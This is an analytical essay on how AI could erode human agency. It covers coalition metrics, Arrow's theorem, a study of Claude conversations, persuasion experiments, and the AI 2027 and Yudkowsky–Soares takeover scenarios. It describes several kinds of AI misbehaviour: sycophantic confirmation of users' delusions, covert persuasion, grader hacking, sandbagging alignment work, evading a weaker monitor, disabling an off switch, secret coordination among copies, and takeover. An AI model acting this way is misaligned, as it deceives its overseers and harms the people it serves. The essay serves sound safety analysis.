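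In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that citizens hardly figure in either slow scenario. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it, so society slides towards disaster with little organised opposition. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

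Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party controls companies more tightly. In some places, people whose jobs depend on AI might form a political bloc against those it has displaced, and the conflict could turn violent. Jedlička thinks such upheavals could begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect.

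Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about organised resistance, though they do argue that AI surveillance and policing could defeat it. The historical examples are only partly reassuring, since Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Timing is the bigger problem, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. In the table, total wages are still rising when the economy is partly automated, so many workers would have little reason to strike until their wages had gone, and by then a strike would have little effect.

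People will probably keep their votes longer than their power to strike, because voting does not depend on being useful to an employer. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* argues that unless automation happens overnight, governments will have to redistribute along the way. That seems likely in democracies and would prevent a great deal of hardship, but it would not by itself give people any say over what the automated economy does.

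Resisting AI might also be costly for people inside organisations. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which a company's board overrules its AI and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better business strategy. The board learns not to overrule the AI, though it still has the legal authority to do so.

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes the same chain of individually sensible decisions but rejects the idea that it is inevitable. Dean Ball works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. Ball also answers the objection that humanity does not control the world today either. No single "we" decides things, Ball argues, but human beings together are still the Earth's main actor, and no other species seriously competes with them. People could lose this collective agency even though no one person ever had it.

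### Could people take their influence back?

Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be effectively irreversible. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), that would require people to have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. A high level of automation does not establish either condition.

Davidson finds it hard to see why people could never regain control from AIs that were not trying to keep it. He thinks the gradual disempowerment thesis requires AI that is aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to look after people's interests. That state might not last, because people would set millions of AIs to work on alignment research. The AIs would either improve alignment or secretly sabotage the work, which would make this a takeover scenario.

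Davidson nevertheless tried to build the strongest version of the thesis and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete by deploying AIs that do not seek power but divert over 99 per cent of what they produce to their own purposes. People who profit from this adopt beliefs that excuse it, and most prefer an AI that flatters them to one that tells them the truth. Governments cannot verify one another's AIs, so they cannot agree to stop. Davidson judged the story coherent but unlikely.

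There are two other ways the loss could last without AIs that want power. First, a country whose food, water and hospitals rely on AI cannot simply switch it off, though it could train people and rebuild the old systems over a generation if somebody still had the authority to order it. Second, a ruling group could use automated police to keep everyone else out of power. That could last a very long time, but the rulers would be people, so humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Permanent disempowerment of everyone is the hardest part of the thesis to defend unless some AIs act to keep what they have.

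Some people would not regard the outcome as a disaster. A comment on Millidge's essay compares AIs to children who deserve to inherit the future, a view that makes a peaceful decline in human influence much less troubling. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit asks whom such an AI would be aligned to. A powerful company or government will probably have built it, after years in which weaker AI reduced ordinary people's influence over companies and governments.

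### Where AI is a force and where it becomes an actor

Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose influence without AIs acting deliberately, or even as agents, as individuals and institutions follow their own incentives. In much of what they describe, AI is indeed part of a structural force, as when employers replace staff with cheaper software or a treasury stops depending on income tax. Another model with the same skills and price would have the same effect. The actors are the companies and governments that use it, though none of them chooses the overall result.

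In other parts of the account, AIs have a larger role. They command a growing share of resources, outcompete people for land and energy, and in some cases "effectively own themselves". An AI cannot outbid a household for farmland unless it has a budget and a use for the land. If a company supplies the budget, the company is the rival bidder, and any profit belongs to its shareholders. For all people to lose out, either AIs must hold property and pursue purposes of their own, or companies must have stopped answering to their owners, as happens in Critch's production web.

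The AIs need to do less in culture, where an ideology that ruins its human followers can survive if AIs keep repeating and recommending it, whether or not they want it to spread. Their selections affect the outcome, much as different pricing models produced different prices, but the AIs don't need a lasting aim. In the harshest version of the automated state, the actor is the state itself, a group agent that pursues its own survival, and its AI officials only have to carry out its procedures.

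The philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, as summarised by Chin and colleagues, separates three ways people could lose power to AI. AIs might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining the future. Domination fits least well with a force that has no aims. A labour market can incapacitate people even if no AI has aims. Disenfranchisement requires AIs that make important decisions, but each might be following somebody's instructions.

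The difference affects which remedies would work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, which would stop AIs from becoming rival owners but would not stop an employer from replacing its staff. They also suggest taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important sectors. That addresses the pressure on employers, but a country that adopts such a tax alone may fall behind countries without one. They accept that such limits would mostly delay the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Governments would also need to know how far the process had gone, which means measuring how much people still decide.

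## Measuring how much people still decide

No statistics office publishes a figure for how much people decide, so the nearest substitute is expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their ratings. They placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks of the next five years. Loss of human agency, rated as a separate risk, was not in the top five, but the experts gave it a 5 to 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, assuming that people take practical precautions.

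The study's scale measures this risk poorly. It defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For harms that can't be counted, such as damage to democracy, the experts had only a verbal standard, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the standards for different harms may not be equivalent. If people grew richer while losing their say over the economy, there might be no deaths or financial losses to record. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* also found experts split over how much control people will keep over essential decisions.

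### Counting who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead suggest a count based on decisive coalitions. They work at RAND, an American research institute, and their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of decision-makers who, when they agree, settle the outcome whatever the rest want. It is minimal if it needs every one of its members to be decisive.

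Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal one needs, and who those members are. They also describe three ways AI could reduce human agency. An organisation can remove people from its decisions, give AI systems some of the power to decide, or let AI systems choose which options people see.

Suppose five officials on a planning board vote by simple majority. Any three of them can settle a question, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. If the board then gives two AI systems a vote each, a majority becomes four of seven. There are now 35 minimal coalitions, and only five of them consist entirely of people.

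| AI votes | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

No official has lost a seat or a vote, but three officials can no longer be sure of outvoting the other two, who win if both AIs side with them. The "all human" column also shows whether the officials could vote the AIs off the board, assuming that this takes an ordinary majority. Any four officials can do it when there are two AI votes, but all five must agree when there are four. With five AI votes, a majority is six of ten, so the officials can no longer remove the AIs without an AI's support, even though the AIs cannot yet win a vote by themselves.

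The total number of minimal coalitions is a poor guide to how much people still decide, because it can rise or fall as they lose influence. It rises from 10 to 462 as the AIs gain votes, which might look like power spreading more widely. It falls if the board automates by dismissing officials instead, since three officials have three minimal coalitions and a single official has one. An auditor would therefore have to look at who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

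Counting coalitions also treats every voter as separate, but the two AI votes might come from copies of one model that nearly always agree. Suppose they always agree, and each official is independently equally likely to vote yes or no. The five officials then split three to two in 62.5 per cent of votes, and the AIs decide the outcome of each of these with only two of the seven votes. An official's chance of casting the deciding vote falls from 37.5 per cent without the AIs to 25 per cent with them.

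Most decisions in a ministry or a company involve no vote. An official who signs whatever an AI recommends is still decisive on paper, as is a board of directors that has learned never to overrule its AI. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests signs that might reveal such cases. An auditor could record how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. These records are useful, but officials may accept 99 recommendations out of 100 either because the AI is usually right or because they have stopped checking. An auditor could tell the difference by inserting recommendations with known mistakes and counting how many the officials catch.

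### Choosing the options

Boudreaux calls AI's control over the options the most subtle of the three routes, because people do not know about options they never see. Even the order in which options come up can determine the outcome. Suppose three officials must choose one project for an empty plot of land, and they rank the projects as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
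| Official A | park | library | pool |
| Official B | library | pool | park |
| Official C | pool | park | library |

Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park, so each project would lose a majority vote to one of the others. The officials therefore hold two votes, first between two of the projects and then between the winner and the third.

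| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| library or pool | library | library or park | park |
| park or pool | pool | pool or library | library |
| park or library | park | park or pool | pool |

The project that enters last always wins, so a system that sets the order can pick the result without casting a vote. The officials could try to prevent this by voting strategically. Under the first order, official B can foresee that the library would lose to the park, B's last choice, and vote for the pool in the first round instead. The pool then beats the park. But a system that predicted this could still get any of the three results by choosing a different order.

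If one project could beat each of the others, the order would not matter, but leaving that project off the list would.

Moon and Boudreaux's three metrics would miss all of this if an auditor applied them only to the final vote. The auditor would still find three human voters, any two of whom could decide the outcome. An audit has to start earlier, with whoever writes the list. This matters because drawing up a list looks like harmless assistance, which many people welcome, but an AI that shortlists projects for a council may also be deciding for it. When the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked people what kind of help they wanted with decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8 per cent chose AI and 28 per cent chose human help. The same people rejected letting AI replace human decision-makers completely.

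An AI system can also act as the voting rule itself. For example, a city might ask a model to read ten thousand residents' comments and write a plan. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) analyses deployed AI systems as social choice functions, which turn many preferences into one outcome, and judges them by the standards theorists apply to voting rules. Such a system is easier to test than a human committee because an auditor could change some of the comments, run the model again and see whose opinions alter the plan.

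### The end state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the erosion of human agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator in the technical sense used in *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016). The best-known result in social choice theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century, is about dictators of this kind. Eaves (2018) presents it in *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* as a basic limit on voting procedures.

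Arrow considered rules that combine people's rankings into one ranking for the group, and set conditions that seem modest. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings. The group's ranking must be consistent, so if it puts the park above the library and the library above the pool, it must also put the park above the pool. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher. The group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions have a dictator.

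The proof shrinks a decisive coalition, meaning one that always gets its way, until one person is left. It splits the coalition into two parts and gives the first part official A's ranking, the second part official B's, and everyone outside the coalition official C's. The whole coalition prefers the library to the pool, so the group must too. If the group ranks the park above the pool, the first part has got its way alone, because nobody else prefers the park to the pool. If it does not, then the library, which ranks above the pool, must also rank above the park, and only the second part wanted that. A further step shows that a part that can get its way alone on one pair of options can do so on every pair, so that part is itself a decisive coalition. Everyone together is a decisive coalition, because the group must follow a unanimous preference. Starting there, splitting repeatedly and keeping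 the decisive part each time eventually leaves one person.

This shrinking happens within the proof, not over time. A rule that meets Arrow's conditions has a dictator from the start, with or without AI. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect AI to push institutions towards Moon and Boudreaux's end state. Majority voting avoids a dictator by giving up consistency, which is why the three officials went round in a circle. That circle gave power to whoever set the order.

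An office whose votes contradict one another might be tempted to have one AI system rank every project. The ranking would be consistent, but if the office always followed it, the system, or whoever instructed it, would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. One better option is a system that also considers how strongly people feel. Arrow's conditions use only rankings, so such a system could give a consistent answer without a dictator, though people might exaggerate their feelings.

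An end state with a single decisive coalition is alarming when that coalition is small or has no people in it, but it isn't always a bad sign. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous has only one decisive coalition, the whole jury, and each juror has a great deal of power.

The mathematics doesn't make the end state permanent either, since a dictator can resign. Boudreaux expects it to last for practical reasons. AIs in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. They also suggest a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government and the military. In June 2026, Boudreaux said that RAND was developing "agency audits"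 to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Moon and Boudreaux's metrics describe institutions, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines individuals. The research team included staff of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two co-writers of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations and summarise common patterns.

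Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first against their own values, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

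Transcripts seldom show what a user really values. A user who asks what to text a partner and copies the answer has handed over a decision, but the text may say exactly what the user wanted to say. The study therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which the models rated on four levels, from none to severe.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they showed signs of having acted on Claude's guidance against their own values. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships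 and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily with what users already suspected than by inventing things, which it seldom did. Some users described ordinary coincidences as proof that people were following them, and Claude confirmed it, sometimes in capital letters. The users then built further suspicions on each confirmation. Other users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and later said the messages hadn't sounded like them.

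Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user had come to believe something false. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. People seem to object to the losses they notice, and it is hard to notice that one of your own beliefs is false.

This is a problem for training, because companies use people's preferences to decide which answers to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, on 360 prompts written to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers that the program scored highest barely changed how often Claude did this.

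Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards riskier subjects does not explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. The rise may reflect changes in the models, in who leaves ratings, or in users' willingness to confide in a chatbot, but the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

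The absolute rates also call for some caution. When people labelled a sample of conversations, more than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of theirs. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The rates could also be too low, because the study examined each conversation separately and missed anyone who later regretted a decision but never told Claude. The study also has no comparison group, and a user who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have asked a wise friend or a fortune-teller.

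Even perfect ratings would not measure human agency as a whole. A prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition. They also leave out the loss of skills unless it affects a person's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values, so they would not count it as a loss if someone who relies on satellite navigation could no longer steer by the stars. That is reasonable for one traveller, but the loss of old skills across a society is one of Boudreaux's reasons why people might never regain control.

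Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two levels. People will probably compete with workers who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those assisted workers are more productive but their work reflects their own values less well, competition could fill the economy with work that doesn't quite reflect what anyone intended. This mechanism is plausible, but the rates in this study were lowest in software and other technical subjects and highest in people's private lives, so the study offers little evidence yet that competition at work is spreading the problem.

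### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A transcript also can't show how a user's opinions would have developed without the chatbot. Researchers need an experiment to find that out. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

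Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the three groups were equal in size and the comparison did not use people's earlier opinions, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between two groups. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the covert effect was small than that there was any effect.

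The gap makes sense if persuasion has two steps. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes them as receiving a message and then accepting it. Researchers guarantee the first step when they arrange an open conversation. Outside a study, someone has to bring up economic policy with the chatbot. If one person in a hundred chose to have a conversation as persuasive as the experiment's, average opinion would move by only about 0.2 points.

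Studies in which researchers arrange the conversation repeatedly find that AI is good at the second step. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters did. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half of the effect remained after a month in British experiments and a third in American ones. At those rates, 7 to 10 of the 21 points would remain after a month.

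Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of such power outside the studies, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could buy access to the models. That fits Velez and colleagues' conclusion that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone into a debate. This lack of evidence is weaker evidence against covert persuasion, because an ordinary opinion poll could not detect a 1-point shift and nobody would know to look for its cause.

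A small shift in opinion can still matter if one company or government can apply it to everyone. Donald Trump won the 2016 American presidential election by carrying three states by less than a point each. Votes depend on more than views about a policy, so a 1-point change in opinion may not produce a 1-point change in votes. But a covert campaign run through a chatbot can reach the people who already use it without their agreeing to listen.

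The size of a shift is also weak evidence of whether a person has lost agency. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Someone who changes their mind after an open argument may be using their agency well, if the arguments are true. The covert chatbot hid its purpose, so its 1-point shift is closer to what theorists of disempowerment fear than the other shift of 21 points.

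### From one person to a whole society

Multiplying these results by the number of people who use chatbots can give a number of troubled conversations, such as Sharma and colleagues' figure of 76,000 a day. The same calculation cannot measure a society's loss of agency, because effects on individuals may cancel out, reinforce one another or bypass the decisions that matter.

Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. If 60 of every 100 people support a policy and 40 oppose it, moving each camp 1 point towards the other side reduces overall support by 0.2 points. A chatbot that moved everyone by the same amount in the same direction would change overall support by 1 point, five times as much.

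Researchers at Princeton University had 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then off. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that with memory on, answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote. The audit did not test whether such answers affect opinion. If they do, Democrats and Republicans would move apart, and the country could become less able to reach decisions even though its average opinion stayed the same.

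Individual gains can add up to a collective loss. Suppose 101 voters must answer a factual question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out, and the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose they all follow the advice of the same AI, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A study of individual voters would find that each had become more reliable, but the majority would now be right only 80 per cent of the time, because whenever the AI is wrong, so is every voter.

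*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines a related problem over a longer period. In its model, people make good decisions by combining their community's general knowledge with knowledge of their own circumstances, and AI changes their incentive to learn. For instance, a gardener who asks a chatbot about a plant disease may get a better answer than from an online forum, but leaves no public discussion for the next gardener to read. Each user can benefit even as the community's shared knowledge stops growing.

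Studies of users also miss the people whom AI replaces. A clerk who decided benefit claims before being replaced by software produces no conversation for anyone to rate, and may hold the same opinions as before. Moon and Boudreaux's metrics would register that loss if someone had recorded who decided the claims before the change. But the metrics would miss a clerk who keeps the job and approves whatever the software recommends.

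An experiment inside an institution could measure how much its officials still decide. Suppose a council uses AI to shortlist grant applications. It could run the same applications through two different models and give each shortlist to several panels of officials. If the awards depended mostly on which model wrote the shortlist and hardly at all on which officials sat on the panel, the officials would be deciding very little, whatever authority the council's rules gave them.

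## One AI takes over: AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In the cases so far, people lost influence without any AI wanting them to. In a takeover, an AI, or many copies of one AI acting together, would seize power to pursue an aim of its own. Competition and prices alone could not explain that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. In 2006 he used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked how one project might reach that position. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. To rule, it or its owner would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other actor.

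### Why an AI might want power

A model gets its aims from training rather than from developers writing them in. As in Christiano's second story, training keeps whatever scores well, and that can include aims nobody chose. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined company that trains a model mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. The graders can check its honesty on well-defined problems, but elsewhere they can't tell an honest claim from one that merely looks honest, so the training rewards looking honest. A real model had already learned to cheat the system that graded it. OpenAI researchers caught it partly because it wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning.

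Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different aims call for the same means, so an unchosen aim could be dangerous even if it seems harmless. An AI with the aim of proving theorems and one with the aim of selling shoes would both do better with more money and more computers, and neither could pursue its aim after being switched off. Theorists call these shared means instrumental aims. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that a means can turn into an end. At first a model works out, task by task, that information and computers would help. This takes effort, so training comes to favour a model that pursues them without working out each time why they are useful.

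Suppose an AI will finish its work unless somebody turns it off, and there is a 10 per cent chance of that if it leaves its off switch alone. If it tries to disable the switch and fails, its overseers will certainly shut it down. Trying therefore improves its chance of finishing only if the attempt is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. A weak AI that aims to finish its work would leave the switch alone, and its overseers would see perfect obedience, but a more capable AI with the same aim might try to disable the switch.

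The threshold depends on what the AI wants. An AI that expects people to give it almost nothing has reason to fight at much worse odds, while one that wants only to finish an hour's work has little use for a country's computers. The argument therefore applies mainly to AIs with open-ended aims. An AI whose aims nobody chose might still care about people. AI 2027 says it is quite plausible that its rebellious AI would care about them to some extent.

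An AI that wants power may still be unable to take it. The usual explanation of how an AI could get far enough ahead is that it does AI research and helps build its successor, which does the research even faster. The table shows this process in *AI 2027*. A research speed of 10 means the leading company makes ten months of ordinary progress in training methods every month. The last column multiplies a two-month lead by that speed.

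| Date in the story | Model | Research speed | Two-month lead, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 6 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 8 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 20 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 100 |

By September, a rival two months behind on the calendar is more than eight years behind, measured in research at the ordinary pace. The effective lead is smaller, because progress also depends on computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. Research at 10 times the speed therefore makes AI improve only about five times as fast overall. Ideas also run out, so if ordinary research would have reached its limits after five years, research at 50 times the speed reaches them in about five weeks. The rival can then catch up, which means the lead is decisive only if the leader uses it before that happens.

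### From automated research to a 6–4 vote

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead writer, broke with OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out events as a group, and collected comments from more than 100 people. It published the scenario in April 2025 as its best guess. The forecast gets weaker after 2026, when AI starts to speed up its own development, and weaker still once the AI is smarter than the people writing about it.

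At the start of the story, people make every important decision. The executives of OpenBrain, an invented American company, put their AI to work on AI research to outpace their American rivals and DeepCent, an invented Chinese company. The American president considers nationalising OpenBrain but holds off on the advice of technology industry leaders. China's government has its spies steal Agent-2.

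OpenBrain then gives up its ways of checking the AI, each time for a good commercial reason. In March 2027 it lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, which improves their reasoning but makes it unreadable to people. By June most of the company's researchers have nothing useful to add. Agent-3 starts advising on how to allocate resources and deal with the government, and managers trust it more as its short-term advice proves sound. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times human thinking speed, and Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity. Researchers rely on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, although Agent-3 can no longer follow Agent-4's reasoning.

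Agent-4 is misaligned and knows it. The safety team grows suspicious when adding random noise improves some of Agent-4's alignment work, as though it had been holding back on purpose. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is only circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4, and the scenario splits into two endings.

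In the race ending, the majority votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Officials find Agent-5 the best adviser they have ever had, and most of those with access talk to it for hours every day. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it mostly keeps to the rules and waits for them to give it more authority, which they do. Agent-5 warns the American military about new Chinese weapons, Chinese AIs warn Beijing about American ones, and both militaries let AIs act without human approval. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs that designed it. Leaders keep their titles, and nearly everybody else lives in luxury without working. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because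 people are in the way of the robot economy.

In the slowdown ending, the majority votes to reassess. Staff cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and question earlier versions separately. Their answers contradict one another, the researchers work out what Agent-4 was hiding, and the company shuts it down. OpenBrain returns to models that reason in English, gives one of them the goals its instructions describe, and uses each trusted model to check the next until it has a superintelligence. Meanwhile, the president forces the other leading American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computers. Between ten and twenty executives and officials now command the most powerful AI in the world, and the story leaves open whether they hand that power to elected institutions. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same team, summarize the two endings as extinction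 and an irreversible concentration of power.

The two endings of AI 2027 have much in common. In both, America and China fill special zones with robot factories, people lose their jobs and live on a state income, and the two countries' AIs make a secret bargain behind a public treaty. The incentives are also nearly the same. Whether people survive depends on whether the American AI has roughly the goals its makers intended. In this story, then, AI is a historical actor in the full sense. Agent-4's aims even outlast it, passing to Agent-5 and then to Consensus-1. But a committee of ten people decides by vote which AI gets built, so the committee is an actor as well.

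Most of the race ending is also a story of gradual disempowerment. The handover, in which people deliberately give AI systems the authority to make decisions for society, takes more than two years, while the violence takes a few hours. Counting how often officials overruled Agent-5 in 2028 would not have shown whether it was a loyal adviser or an enemy waiting to act. Kulveit and colleagues would worry in either case, but anyone worried about takeover would need to know which it was.

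### Yudkowsky and Soares on why the builder hardly matters

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, whether its builder is American or Chinese and whether or not there is a race.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mainly compares AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people ended up liking sweetness. When they became clever enough, they invented sweeteners with almost no energy, such as sucralose. Nobody who studied those ancestors could have predicted this, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's tastes will be just as hard to predict from its training. Very few of the things it might want require living, free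 human beings. Even without hating people, it would use the materials and energy they depend on, and it might want to stop them from building a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers can test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over, but the method has to work on the first system that is strong enough. The off switch example shows why success with weak systems is poor evidence that the method will work on a strong one. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly cannot repair after launch.

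The book includes its own story, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and releases a disease, after which people depend on AI for treatments and labour. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the details, because a person playing the best chess program can foresee who will win without knowing which moves it will make. Their argument doesn't require any particular event to happen, so it is harder to refute than a scenario, but also harder to check.

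The two accounts disagree about whether AI can help to align AI. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, researchers succeed after a few months of frantic work with transparent models, though AI 2027 calls its technical assumptions for this ending optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe this approach would work, because people would have to judge the work of a system that may be deceiving them. They want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI by treaty, and to use military force if a country defies it.

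The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can produce surprising aims, but it doesn't make the book's conclusion nearly certain. Natural selection had no plan for what people should enjoy, while developers have a plan for their models, can examine their internal workings, and can retrain them when they see a problem. Models also learn from human writing, which gives them a much better starting point for understanding what people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly answer that understanding people is different from caring about them, but that doesn't establish how likely their predicted outcome is.

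By their argument, the outcome would be the same whichever company built the superintelligence, as in Critch's agent-agnostic process. It would also be the same with a different misaligned superintelligence, because nearly all of them would want resources and safety from interference. So although the AI causes the disaster deliberately, its particular aim explains very little about why the disaster happened. The outcome would have been different only if the AI had one of the few aims that leave room for people. On this view, the human decision that matters most is whether to build a superintelligence at all.

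### Would the copies act as one agent?

In AI 2027, Agent-4 is a name for 300,000 running copies of a program. The company starts and stops copies all day, so no single copy minds being shut down. But the collective does protect itself and try to grow, as companies do, because this helps with everything else it wants. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore treat the copies as one character. If the collective has a way of making decisions, it is a group agent in List and Pettit's sense.

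Copies with the same dispositions can still have opposed interests. If each wants its own task to succeed, a copy negotiating for a buyer and a copy negotiating for the seller are opponents. They will work together only if they want the same thing for the world, such as more influence for Agent-4.

The copies would also have to keep their plan secret. If each of the 300,000 copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving it away, the chance that none did would be 74 per cent. If the risk for each copy were one in 100,000, that chance would fall to 5 per cent. Real copies would not be independent. Whatever keeps one copy quiet may keep them all quiet, but overseers who find a question that makes one copy confess can ask the rest the same question.

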